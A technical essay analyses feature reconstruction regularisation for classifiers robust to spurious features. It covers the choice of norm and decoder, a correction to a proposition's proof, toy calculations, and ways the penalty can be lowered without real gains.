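Limiting the decoder is a repair that fits FRR better. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as how much a given family of models can improve its predictions by using z. An encrypted message has the same Shannon information as the plain text, but almost none of it is usable to someone without the key. For linear decoders with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the total variance of the features, where R² is the fraction of the variance that a linear regression explains.

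This quantity is finite and easy to compute. It is best computed for each feature within each class, because colour predicts shape across classes in the training data. In the toy example, the colour-only head's logit explains none of the within-class variance in shape, while the balanced head's explains half.

### Stored in the logits but not used

Information about shape can be recoverable from the logits without influencing the decision, because the decoder and the softmax use the logits differently. The case for FRR assumes that if the logits contain shape, shape must influence the decision. Two counterexamples to this assumption follow from the algebra of the loss, rather than from observations of trained FRR heads.

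The first adds the same vector v to every column of W, which shifts every logit by the same amount, vᵀf(x). Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they don't change. Suppose a two-class head computes the logits (c, −c) from a colour feature c. For a swan with c = 1.2 and a shape feature s = 0.8, these are (1.2, −1.2). Adding s to both gives (2.0, −0.4). The difference is still 2.4 and the probability of "swan" is still 92%, but half the sum of the logits is now s and half their difference is c. Both features can therefore be reconstructed perfectly, even though the classifier still relies entirely on colour.

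Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the cross-entropy, whose gradients with respect to the k logits always sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the reconstruction term alone therefore determines this shared shift. At most one of the k dimensions is free in this way, which is half of them for two classes with two logits and a tenth for ten classes.

Ordinary classifiers already store information in the shift. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to rebuild pictures from the 1,000 logits of ImageNet classifiers. For a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial attacks, adding a constant of up to 0.3 to every logit mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the rebuilt picture. Brightening the original pictures also shifted the logits. The effect was weaker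 in a normally trained ResNet-152. Teterwak and colleagues point out that nothing in training encourages the classifier to store such information in the shift. They also rebuilt misclassified pictures about as faithfully as correctly classified ones, so logits can preserve detailed information about an object even when the predicted label is wrong.

One can detect this failure by subtracting the mean logit from each logit vector, fitting a new decoder to the result, and comparing R² for the core features before and after the subtraction. A large drop means that the head was storing those features in the shift common to all the logits. Giving the decoder only mean-subtracted logits during training would prevent the problem.

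The second counterexample is a three-class head that uses one direction of logit differences for colour and another, scaled by 0.001, for shape. Shape then changes a prediction only when two logits are almost tied, but the decoder can still recover it by multiplying by 1,000. Kunin and colleagues note that a linear autoencoder's error stays the same if the encoder is multiplied by any invertible matrix G and the decoder by G⁻¹. So with the best linear decoder, the FRR penalty depends only on the space that the columns of W span. The cross-entropy still determines how strongly each direction in that space affects the logits, and it favoured colour to begin with.

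This has a precedent in image translation. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two networks, one that turns aerial photographs into maps and one that turns the maps back into photographs, trained with a penalty on the difference between the original and reconstructed photographs. On the map, a white roof with black dots looked plain grey, but the first network had hidden details such as the dots in a faint pattern that the second network amplified. Adding noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range disrupted the reconstruction almost completely.

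FRR-L is less prone to this than a pair of deep networks. Its decoder is linear, starts with small weights and trains briefly, so it may never reach the large weights that amplification needs. Weight decay on both W and φ also discourages large weights, since a decoder weight 1,000 times as large adds a million times as much to the penalty. Kunin and colleagues proved that such a penalty forces the encoder and decoder of a pure linear autoencoder to be transposes of each other. That equality need not hold with a cross-entropy term, but weight decay still penalises amplification.

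The test that Chu and colleagues used applies directly here. It adds noise to the logits that is too small to change more than a few predictions, while keeping the decoder fixed. If the reconstruction error for the core features rises sharply, the head has stored them in variations of the logits that are too small to have much effect on its predictions.

The gap between the information logits contain and the information the model uses probably widens with the number of logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, then trained linear probes to predict the picture's properties from the logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the top two logits identified the object's colour 14% of the time, against 12% by chance. With 30 to 40 logits, roughly the number of layers in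 the model, accuracy rose to 84%. Probes on the larger sets of logits could also predict properties that the question had not mentioned. Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, and the same is true of FRR's decoder.

Measuring how much a classifier uses a feature requires intervening on the features. On MNIST-CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues replaced the digit features with their average, so that only the photograph could distinguish the classes. Accuracy was 52.7% for the cross-entropy head, 59.1% for the FRR-L head, and 65.1% for a head trained on the same backbone with shuffled digits. FRR-L thus closed about half the gap between the cross-entropy head and the shuffled-digit head, so at least some of what it added to the logits affected the predictions. Neither counterexample can arise in the Coloured MNIST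 experiment, because the linear decoder's only input is a single logit, which also determines the class.

Averaging is a lenient test, though, because even a weak contribution from the photograph can decide the class when the digit features are held constant. The randomisation test of Shah and colleagues, applied to the photograph features, is stricter.

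## Choosing the norm

The reconstruction term combines the errors, one per feature, into a single number. The way it combines them determines whether five features that nearly duplicate colour count five times or once. The usual choices are the sum of the absolute errors (the ℓ1 norm), the square root of the sum of the squared errors (the ℓ2 norm, often used without the root) and the largest absolute error (the maximum norm, written ℓ∞). Addepalli and colleagues prove their result for the maximum norm.

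### How copies count

The toy data from the max-margin example has d copies of colour and one of shape. Suppose the head is scaled so that its logit is a weighted average, (1 − s) × colour + s × shape, and the decoder uses the logit as its guess for every feature. If colour and shape differ by δ on some picture, the guess misses each copy of colour by sδ and shape by (1 − s)δ. The norms combine these errors as follows.

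| Norm | Penalty | Best s | Colour : shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute errors | (ds + 1 − s) δ | 0 | 1 : 0 |
| Sum of squared errors | (ds² + (1 − s)²) δ² | 1/(d + 1) | d : 1 |
| Largest error | max(s, 1 − s) δ | 1/2 | 1 : 1 |

The number of copies, d, appears in the first two penalties but not the third. For norms in between, where the penalty adds up the pth powers of the errors, the best ratio of colour to shape is d^(1/(p−1)) to 1, which falls towards 1:1 as p rises. With five copies, the ratio is 5:1 at p = 2, 1.7:1 at p = 4 and 1.2:1 at p = 10. With 462 colour features and 50 shape features, squared error gives 9.2:1 and the maximum norm still gives 1:1.

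Boyd's *Data fitting, approximation, and estimation* describes the general behaviour behind this. Large errors affect the ℓ1 norm least, so its solutions leave many errors at or near zero and a few large ones. The maximum norm depends only on the largest error, so its solutions keep all the errors within the narrowest possible range. In the toy data, minimising the ℓ1 norm leaves one large error on shape and reproduces all five copies of colour perfectly. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, describes robust penalties such as Huber's as less sensitive to outliers. They would make matters worse here, because the outlier is shape, the core feature.

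A trained decoder can do slightly better than repeating the logit. Allowing for this, the results for five copies are:

| Criterion | Colour : shape | Accuracy when colour becomes neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin, no reconstruction term | 5 : 1 | 70% |
| Sum of absolute errors | 1 : 0 | 50% |
| Sum of squared errors | 5.28 : 1 | 68.9% |
| Largest error | 1 : 1 | 100% |

Two of the three norms do worse than having no reconstruction term at all.

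Under ℓ1, a head that uses only colour has a much lower error than a balanced head. The average gap between colour and shape is 1/3. The balanced head misses each of the six features by half the gap, for a total error of 6 × 1/6 = 1.0. The colour-only head reproduces the five copies of colour exactly and misses shape by at most 1/3, or 0.327 with the best decoder. No other head does better. Even without the copies, a head that uses a single feature has a slightly lower error than the balanced head, at 0.327 against 0.333.

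Squared error favours the directions of greatest variance, as in the theorem that Kunin and colleagues start from, so it amounts to principal component analysis (PCA). For the case of one logit, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, note that the best weights lie along the leading eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, whatever the distribution, and that using the same weights for encoder and decoder costs nothing. For the toy features, the ratio r of colour to shape in that eigenvector solves

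r² − (13/12)(d − 1) r − d = 0,

which gives 5.28 for d = 5. When colour becomes neutral, accuracy is 1/2 + 1/r, or 68.9%. The head is slightly more lopsided than the max-margin one because the decoder does not repeat the logit exactly. It scales each guess to suit the feature, and this slightly favours the larger group.

The balanced head is more robust, but it reconstructs most features worse (five out of six in this example). Worst-case versions of PCA involve a similar trade-off. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few directions that describe data from several regions at once, using measurements of the exchange of carbon dioxide, water and energy between land and air. Over 20 splits of the regions, optimising for the worst region instead of the pooled data raised the explained variance in the worst training region by a median of 25.6%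 and in the worst unseen region by 16.6%. Average explained variance in the training regions fell by 7.5%. The paper takes the worst case over regions, whereas FRR takes it over features, so these figures are an example of the trade-off, not an estimate of its size for a classifier.

### Proposition 3.2 and its proof

The theoretical case for FRR rests on Proposition 3.2 of the paper by Addepalli and colleagues. It considers every head that classifies the toy data correctly, together with every linear decoder, and minimises

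E[ maxᵢ (fᵢ − φᵢ z)² ],

the average over pictures of the largest squared error. Any minimiser, it states, gives the d copies of colour the same total weight as the single shape feature. The statement is correct, but the proof in the 2022 version has two gaps.

If a is the total weight on colour and b is the weight on shape, then z = a × colour + b × shape. The averages of colour² and shape² are both 13/12. The average of colour × shape is 1, because both features contain the label. The average of z × colour is therefore 13a/12 + b. The proof leaves out the b, which comes from the colour × shape term, so its formula gives a loss of 0.82 at equal weights, about twenty times too high.

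With the cross-term restored, the best decoder leaves these average squared errors:

- colour: (25/144) b² / E[z²]
- shape: (25/144) a² / E[z²]

where E[z²] = (13/12)(a² + b²) + 2ab. Suppose the larger of the two weights is 1. The larger error then has a fixed numerator, and its denominator is greatest when the other weight is also 1. Equal weights therefore minimise the larger error, at (25/144)/(25/6) = 1/24. The incorrect formula happens to have its minimum in the same place.

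The other gap is that the proof averages each feature's squared error over the pictures and then takes the largest average, whereas the proposition takes the largest squared error on each picture and then averages. The largest average can be smaller than the average of the largest errors but never larger, so minimising one does not always minimise the other, though it does here. With equal weights of 1, the best decoder weight is 1/2 for every feature. The error on colour is then (colour − shape)/2, and the error on shape is the negative of that. All six errors have the same size on every picture, so both quantities equal 1/24. For any other ratio of weights, the largest average is above 1/24, so the average of the largest errors is too.

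Training uses the maximum norm without the square, and the result holds there as well. For any two decoder weights φ_c and φ_s, the logit cancels out of this combination of errors:

φ_s × (colour error) − φ_c × (shape error) = φ_s × colour − φ_c × shape.

If both decoder weights are positive, the larger error is therefore at least |p × colour − (1 − p) × shape|, with p = φ_s/(φ_c + φ_s). The average of this expression is convex in p and symmetric about p = 1/2, so it has its minimum there, which is 1/6. The balanced head reaches this bound. Decoder weights of opposite signs give much larger errors.

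Equal weights minimise the maximum norm even when shape is noisier than colour, which is useful because a complex core feature is likely to be the noisier one. Addepalli and colleagues also trained FRR on 500 points per class from this distribution, and the resulting boundary gave both features equal importance despite the copying.

### The features must vary within each class

FRR favours the balanced head only because of pictures on which colour and shape differ. In the toy data they differ only through the noise. Let both noise terms have variance σ² and correlation ρ within each class. Under the squared maximum norm, the penalty is then σ²(1 − ρ)/2 for the balanced head and about 2σ²(1 − ρ) for the colour-only head. The difference between these penalties goes to zero as σ² does. If colour and shape are both exactly +1 for every swan and −1 for every bear, either feature reconstructs the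 other perfectly and FRR does not favour either head.

The two losses are 0.042 and 0.160 with noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0004 and 0.0017 with a tenth of that noise. Variation that the two features share does not help either. If swans with whiter feathers always had longer necks, ρ would be close to 1 and colour would still substitute for shape.

Netrapalli, one of FRR's inventors, lists both of the conditions this implies as caveats in the 2023 slides *Towards neural networks robust to distributions shifts*: FRR needs "relatively diverse representations" and "some conditional variance between core and spurious features". Another Netrapalli slide deck, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, lists them as requirements.

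*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) provides a way to quantify the second condition using the Schur complement of the covariance matrix. For Gaussian data, this is the variance left in the spurious feature once the core feature is known. For two features with variance 1 and correlation α, it is 1 − α², whichever feature is known. In the toy data, the corresponding quantity is 13/12 − 12/13 = 0.160, which is exactly the colour-only head's squared error on shape.

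Exceptions to the cue also supply this variance. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each feature is either +1 or −1. If colour disagrees with shape in 5% of pictures, α is 0.9 and 19% of the variance in shape remains once colour is known. If they disagree in 1% of pictures, 4% remains, and if they never disagree, none remains. A dataset of only white swans and black bears is therefore the hardest case for FRR, which then depends on some swans looking more swan-like than others of the same colour.

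Measuring the variation within classes before training checks this condition and also reveals neural collapse. A larger λ can compensate for limited useful variation, but it also increases the pressure to reconstruct whatever else varies within classes, such as lighting or cropping.

### Two ways to take the maximum

The absolute errors for a batch of pictures form a table with a row for each picture and a column for each feature. Addepalli and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this table to one number.

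The per-picture version, which they write ℓ1,∞, takes the largest error in each row and averages these over the batch. The per-feature version, ℓ∞,1, averages each column and then takes the largest average. In code, with `E` as the table of errors:

```
per_picture = E.amax(dim=1).mean()
per_feature = E.mean(dim=0).amax()
```

Proposition 3.2 describes the squared form of the per-picture version, and its proof describes the squared form of the per-feature version. On the toy data, both versions reach their minimum of 1/6 at the balanced head. They are the same for a batch of one picture.

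In the per-picture version, the gradient from each picture passes only through the feature with the largest error, so a batch of 32 can change at most 32 rows of the decoder matrix φ. In the per-feature version, all 32 pictures contribute, but only through one feature, so each step changes only one row. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and 3,000 training steps, the per-picture version makes at most 96,000 row updates, or about 47 per feature if they are spread evenly. The per-feature version makes 3,000, or about 1.5 per feature. Momentum in the optimiser carries some updates over to later steps, and the head W receives a gradient in every step, but the decoder may still be far from its best values when training stops.

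This matters because both versions start from a decoder close to zero, so each feature's initial error is about as large as the feature itself. Training therefore fits the largest features first. A feature whose error never becomes the largest gets no reconstruction gradient, however badly the decoder reconstructs it. Fitting φ by least squares before training the head would give every feature a reasonable starting point.

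A smooth substitute for the maximum spreads the gradient over more features. Diamandis (2023), in *Applications*, notes that an exponential penalty approximates the maximum norm. One form of this is

(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β |errorᵢ|),

which approaches the largest error as β grows. Smoothing brings back some dependence on copies, though. For a picture on which colour and shape differ by 1/3, five copies give a best ratio of about 2.9:1 at β = 10 and 1.1:1 at β = 100.

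How ties are handled matters less. PyTorch's `torch.amax` splits the gradient evenly between equal largest values, whereas `torch.max` over a single dimension passes it to one of them. Exact copies of a feature would tie if their decoder weights were equal. At the balanced solution in the toy data, all six features tie, so an even split gives the colour copies five sixths of the gradient. The resulting step moves the head slightly off balance, and the next step moves it back.

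### Feature scale and irrelevant features

The maximum norm is unaffected by the number of copies of a feature, but it does depend on their size. Suppose the backbone outputs colour and shape once each, with colour multiplied by five. The errors for colour and shape become 5sδ and (1 − s)δ, which are equal at s = 1/6. The best head then gives colour five times the influence of shape, the same imbalance that five copies produce in the max-margin classifier. Squared error makes the imbalance worse, at about 25:1.

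Fries and colleagues found a related effect in their worst-case problem, where normalising each region's covariance before taking the worst case generally changes the result. In ordinary PCA, dividing the single covariance matrix by its total variance does not change the result. Any method that compares errors and keeps the largest depends on the units of those errors.

Feature scales can differ widely in transformers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows outlier activations in GPT2-Medium that occur in the same feature channels at every token position, regardless of the input. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports absolute activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers. Both papers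 measure hidden states in language models, and a classifier built on such a backbone may have milder outliers in its penultimate features. If the outliers are not milder, one channel could determine the whole reconstruction term.

Subtracting each feature's mean removes the part of an outlier that is the same for every input. Dividing by the feature's standard deviation over the training set then puts the features on a common scale, which restores the 1:1 ratio in the example above. The scaling should apply to the features that the decoder reconstructs, and the head can keep using the original ones.

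The two versions also differ in how much weight they give to features that are rarely active. Suppose one feature has an error of 10 on one picture in a hundred and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.5 on every picture. The per-picture version then averages 0.595, and the rare feature accounts for a sixth of that. The per-feature version equals 0.5, and the rare feature contributes nothing. The per-picture version is therefore more sensitive to occasional large errors, but it may also be better at keeping features that matter only for a small group of pictures.

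Standardising has a drawback, because the maximum norm treats irrelevant features like any others. For example, a dataset might have one copy each of colour and shape, plus a third feature that is noise between −0.5 and 0.5, unrelated to the label. Under the squared per-feature version, the best head gives the noise a weight of 1.39, against 1 each for colour and shape. The head still classifies every training example correctly, but accuracy when colour becomes neutral falls from 100% to 96%. After standardising, the noise weight rises to 2, the largest that still lets the head classify the training data correctly, and accuracy falls to 92%. PCA would give the noise feature no weight.

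Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explored how FRR behaves with "severely non-relevant features". A reasonable precaution is to exclude from the penalty any feature whose mean hardly differs between classes, and to set a minimum for the standard deviation used for scaling so that nearly constant features are not magnified. Excluding features by their means would also remove any core feature that separates the classes only in combination with others, so it is worth checking which features are removed.

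### What the experiments say about the norm

Addepalli and colleagues obtained their gain on MNIST-CIFAR-10 with the maximum norm. The gain is evidence that a reconstruction term with the maximum norm is better than no reconstruction term, but they did not report the same run with ℓ1 or squared error.

The paper's DomainBed results are harder to interpret. The hyperparameter search included ℓ1 alongside both versions of the maximum norm, although the toy analysis predicts that ℓ1 will favour the copied feature. The search tried only eight random combinations per left-out domain, so if the three norms were equally likely, each was tried fewer than three times on average, with a different λ and learning rate each time. The reported accuracies may therefore mix all three norms. The DomainBed ablation varies the decoder but does not compare norms.

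ℓ1 may do little harm on these datasets. The toy example has a single logit, so colour and shape must compete for it. With two logits, a head can pass on both features exactly, and the penalty is zero under every norm. In a classifier with seven or more logits, once the copies of colour are well reconstructed, most of the remaining ℓ1 error comes from other features. The choice of norm should therefore matter most for tasks with two or three classes, which include most of the standard worst-group benchmarks. Retraining only the head takes little compute, so this can be tested directly by running all three norms with the same λ values and learning rates on standardised features.

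## Choosing the decoder

The decoder determines how clearly the logits must express a feature before the penalty drops. Addepalli and colleagues tried three kinds and got the best results with a free matrix φ, trained alongside the head. The other two were a tied decoder, which reuses the head's weights W, and a two-layer neural network.

### Free and tied linear decoders

If the decoder φ is an unconstrained linear map, the columns of W must span directions from which φ can reconstruct the features. The scale of W is unrestricted, because φ can undo any rescaling.

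A tied decoder reconstructs the features as WWᵀf(x). This reconstruction is accurate only if the columns of W are close to orthonormal (perpendicular unit vectors), which is why *Switched linear encoding with rectified linear autoencoders* (2013) describes tying as an implicit orthonormality constraint. Tying is a milder constraint than the penalty ‖WWᵀ − I‖, because WWᵀ only has to preserve the features that occur in the data.

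Tying also fixes the size of the logits. For the swan with features (1.2, 1.2, 0.8) and a head with three weights of 0.58, the logit is 1.85 and each reconstructed feature is 1.07. Multiplying the weights by 10 would raise each reconstructed feature to 107.

A less obvious drawback of tying is that it brings back the effect of copying. A tied decoder rebuilds each feature with the same weight that the head gives it. In the toy data with five copies of colour and one of shape, all six features are about equally large, so the decoder, and therefore the head, must weight them about equally. Five of the six weights then go to colour. The table shows the average largest error for two heads, each with its best scale.

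| Head | Colour : shape | Free decoder | Tied decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight on every feature | 5 : 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Balanced | 1 : 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The maximum norm favours the balanced head when the decoder is free, but roughly the 5:1 ratio of the max-margin classifier when the decoder is tied. Squared error favours a similar ratio with either decoder, so tying the decoder does no extra harm with squared error.

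One advantage of tying the decoder's weights to the head's is that the head can't lower the penalty by storing shape in tiny logit differences. If the head gives a direction a weight of 0.001, the decoder does too, so only a millionth of the component along that direction remains in the reconstruction. The head can still store shape in a shift common to all the logits.

### What a two-layer decoder can read

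Suppose colour and shape can each be 0.5 or 1.5 in a swan, independently of each other, and −0.5 or −1.5 in a bear. One head computes colour + 0.1 × shape, so its logit has only a trace of shape. A balanced head computes colour + shape. There are four kinds of swan:

| Colour | Shape | Logit with a trace of shape | Balanced logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2.0 |
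| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 3.0 |

The trace gives every kind of swan its own logit. A decoder with seven hidden ReLU units can map these four values, and the four for bears, to exactly the right features. A linear decoder can't, because its estimate of shape must rise or fall steadily with the logit, while the true values go up, down and up again. The trace lets it explain only 1% of the variation in shape within a class, against 50% for the balanced head. The average squared errors on shape, with the best decoder of each kind, are:

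| Head | Linear decoder | Two-layer decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Colour with a trace of shape | 0.38 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The two-layer decoder thus favours the wrong head. The balanced head gives two different kinds of swan the same logit, so no decoder can tell them apart. But if colour took the value +0.5 or −0.5 at random, the head with the trace would be right only half the time.

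The perfect reconstruction depends on gaps between the possible values of colour, which leave room for the trace. Neural collapse could create such gaps in a real network. If colour were exactly +1 for every swan and −1 for every bear, three hidden units could recover a continuously varying shape feature from a trace of any size.

Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of predictors never raises its lowest achievable loss. For any given head, a more flexible decoder can therefore only lower the penalty or leave it unchanged. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies maps from a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm, and shows that under mild conditions an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for randomly initialised networks.

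If the decoder is strong, the reconstruction penalty might already be low for an ERM head and do little to change it. Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator that recovered colours, textures and backgrounds from the logits of ImageNet classifiers trained without a reconstruction term. An older, weaker generator, given the same logits, captured colour and texture but lost the shapes of objects. Four people compared the two on 64 pictures and judged the stronger generator's version closer to the original 87.5% of the time.

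Nonlinear decoders may have an advantage too. Conde Mendes and colleagues studied data with two hidden factors that are uncorrelated but dependent. For example, one factor might tend to be large when the square of the other is large. An autoencoder with a single nonlinear unit can find both factors, while a linear one finds only the factor with high variance, even though its reconstruction error is lower. This advantage may not apply to spurious features, since colour and shape both correlate with the label and so with each other. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a decoder by its reconstruction error.

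### The ablation

Addepalli and colleagues compared the decoders on three DomainBed datasets (PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita), retraining only the head. The table shows OOD accuracy and also includes their main FRR-L result, which uses the free linear decoder.

| Decoder | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 66.0 |
| Tied | 85.2 | 68.2 | 49.4 | 67.6 |
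| Two-layer | 84.6 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 67.6 |
| Free linear | 85.7 | 68.4 | 53.7 | 69.3 |

The paper prints the ERM average as 65.3, but the three accuracies in that row average 66.0. The tied and two-layer decoders therefore gained 1.6 points over ERM, not 2.3.

The tied and two-layer decoders have equal averages, but their results differ across datasets. The tied decoder trailed the free one by 4.3 points on TerraIncognita, but by only 0.5 points on PACS and 0.2 on OfficeHome, gaps about the size of the variation between runs. The two-layer decoder was worse than the free one on all three datasets and worse than ERM on two. The evidence against a deeper decoder is therefore more consistent than the evidence against tying.

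Addepalli and colleagues believe that tying constrains W too strictly and so reduces accuracy on the training domains. They think a deeper decoder is too lenient, because it may rebuild complex features from less information in the logits. The swan example supports the second explanation. So does the size of the two-layer decoder's deficit on OfficeHome, though one dataset is weak evidence. OfficeHome has 65 classes, against 7 and 10 for the other datasets, so a flexible decoder has the most logits to combine there.

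The explanation for tying is less convincing. Orthonormal columns still allow logits as large as the length of the feature vector, so classification need not get worse when that length is 20 or 30. If the copying effect returned, that would also explain a lower score, without any loss of accuracy on the training domains. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing the accuracy on the training domains and how much the head uses core features relative to spurious ones, but the ablation reports only accuracy on unseen domains.

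The ablation also covers only three of the five DomainBed datasets and a single nonlinear depth, with no fine-tuning of the backbone. The two-layer decoder might have done better with fewer hidden units or with weight decay, but the ablation tests neither. If the random search also chose a separate norm and λ for each decoder, the rows differ in those settings as well as in the decoder.

### Bias and centring

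The simplest decoder in the paper is φz, with no bias term. Suppose a ReLU feature is 11 for swans and 9 for bears, while a single logit is +2 for swans and −2 for bears. The φ with the lowest squared error is 0.5, which reconstructs the feature as +1 and −1, 10 too low in both cases. With a bias of 10, the same φ reconstructs the feature exactly. Without the bias, the maximum norm would mostly depend on which feature has the largest mean.

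The decoder should therefore be φz + b. Under squared error, the best bias is

b = mean(f) − φ · mean(z).

Substituting this into the loss gives the equivalence with centring that Kunin and colleagues proved. The best bias can differ from this value under the maximum norm, so it is better to initialise b to this value and train it.

When there are several logits, adding a bias to the decoder can let the logits store shape without the classification depending on it. Without a bias, the decoder needs some combination of logits that stays constant across pictures, and the shift common to all logits can provide this constant without affecting the classification. A bias frees that shift to store shape instead. It is therefore sensible to subtract the mean logit from the decoder's input when adding a bias.

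### Weight decay and the order of updates

Weight decay on the decoder limits amplification, but its strength depends on λ. With squared error and a decay term α‖φ‖², the best decoder for a fixed head is a ridge regression:

φ = E[f zᵀ] (E[z zᵀ] + (α/λ) I)⁻¹.

For a single centred logit with a variance of 4 and α = 0.0001, the decay shrinks φ by only 0.2% at λ = 0.01. At λ = 10⁻⁶, the bottom of the range that Addepalli and colleagues searched, it shrinks φ by 96%, which leaves the decoder close to useless. Keeping α/λ fixed while searching over λ avoids this.

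Too much decay on both W and φ can also remove the core feature. In the pure linear autoencoder of Kunin and colleagues, equal decay on both matrices erases every direction whose variance is below the decay constant. Suppose the backbone has 462 identical colour features and 50 identical shape features, each with a variance of one, and colour is uncorrelated with shape. The colour direction then has a variance of 462 and the shape direction has a variance of 50. A decay constant of 60, relative to the reconstruction term, would erase shape but shrink colour by only 13%.

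*σ-PCA* (2023), a paper on linear autoencoders, gives the encoder's gradient as the reconstruction error multiplied by the decoder's weights. This suggests a weakness in training W (the encoder here) and φ (the decoder) together from the start. If φ starts near zero, W receives almost no reconstruction gradient, and its first steps depend almost entirely on cross-entropy.

Alternating between updates to φ and W avoids this. With W fixed, the φ that minimises the squared error can be found by solving k linear equations for each feature, which takes almost no time for 7 or 10 classes. One can refit φ this way, take a few gradient steps on W, and repeat. With a linear decoder, the full loss is convex in W for fixed φ and in φ for fixed W, under any of the norms. Under the maximum norm, the least-squares φ only approximates the best φ, so a few gradient steps on φ should follow each refit. With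 a two-layer decoder, φ has no closed-form solution and the loss lacks this convexity.

Joint training can also encourage faint codes. In CycleGAN experiments by Chu and colleagues, one network hid details of a photograph in a map, and a second network reconstructed the photograph from the map. As training went on, the second network became more sensitive to small signals, so a smaller change to a map was enough to make it produce a chosen photograph. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) proposes making the reconstruction loss sensitive to low-amplitude noise, because such noise can destroy the hidden signal.

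The same remedy should work for FRR if the decoder receives slightly noisy logits during training. In the swan example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes 0.55 hard to distinguish from 0.65 but rarely confuses 1.0 with 2.0. The noise's standard deviation should be a fixed fraction of the logits' standard deviation. Otherwise, training could make the noise negligible by scaling up all the logits.

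### Telling the decoder's work from the head's

The penalty can fall because the head's logits now carry more information about shape, or because the decoder has become better at recovering information they already carried. To tell which, one can freeze the ERM head, fit a new decoder of the same kind to its logits, and compare that decoder's error on held-out pictures with the error for the FRR head. If the errors are similar, the penalty fell mostly because the decoder improved. Fitting a new linear decoder to each head's logits is a useful second comparison. In the swan example, a two-layer decoder recovers shape perfectly from the trace, while a linear one explains 1% of the variation in shape within a class.

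A flexible decoder can also memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained small classifiers called probes to predict the part of speech of each word from a language model's internal states. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

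| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The extra layer added 0.1 points of real accuracy and 21.6 points of memorisation. Hewitt and Liang found that weight decay could also improve selectivity, but dropout did not reliably do so. Anyone retrying a nonlinear decoder should therefore start with about ten hidden units and some weight decay.

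For FRR, a similar control is to shuffle the feature vectors among pictures of the same class and train the decoder to predict the shuffled vectors from the logits. Any variation within a class that the decoder then explains on its training pictures is memorisation. A linear decoder with seven logits, fitted to 1,000 pictures of one class, should explain about 0.7% of this variation by chance. If a two-layer decoder explains much more, we can learn little about the head from that decoder's training error.

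## Fine-tuning the backbone without losing features

FRR-L can only use what the backbone already encodes, which seriously limits it on MNIST-CIFAR-10. A head fitted to the ERM backbone with shuffled digits reached 65.1% from the photograph features, while Addepalli and colleagues reached 88.5% by training the same architecture from scratch with shuffled digits. Fine-tuning the backbone might recover part of the difference. But once the features can change, the network can lower the reconstruction penalty by making them easier to reconstruct, without putting more information into the logits.

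### How the penalty can fall for the wrong reason

The crudest way to lower the reconstruction error is to shrink the features. Halving every feature, doubling the head's weights and halving the decoder's weights leaves the logits unchanged and halves the reconstruction error.

Overwriting a feature does more damage. In the toy data, which has two copies of colour and one of shape, one swan has the features (1.2, 1.2, 0.8). If the backbone replaces shape with a third copy of colour, the features become (1.2, 1.2, 1.2), and a single logit can reconstruct them exactly. Addepalli and colleagues warn of this degenerate solution, in which the backbone outputs only copies of one simple feature.

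The features can also lose everything except the class, as happens in neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave this state its name and observed it in networks that kept training long after the training error had reached zero. As the features of each class converge to the class mean, three other changes occur:

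- Measured from the overall mean, the class means become equally long and equally far apart. With k classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(k − 1).
- The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With two classes the cosine is −1, so the two means lie on opposite sides of the overall mean. In the toy data, every swan would have the features (1, 1, 1) and every bear (−1, −1, −1). Two swans that started with features (1.2, 1.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.7, 1.3) would become identical. A head with the weights (1, 1, 0) then gives logits of 2 and −2, and a decoder that multiplies them by 0.5 reconstructs every feature exactly. A suitable decoder can do the same for a head that uses only the third feature. The penalty is zero in both cases because the features now depend only on the class.

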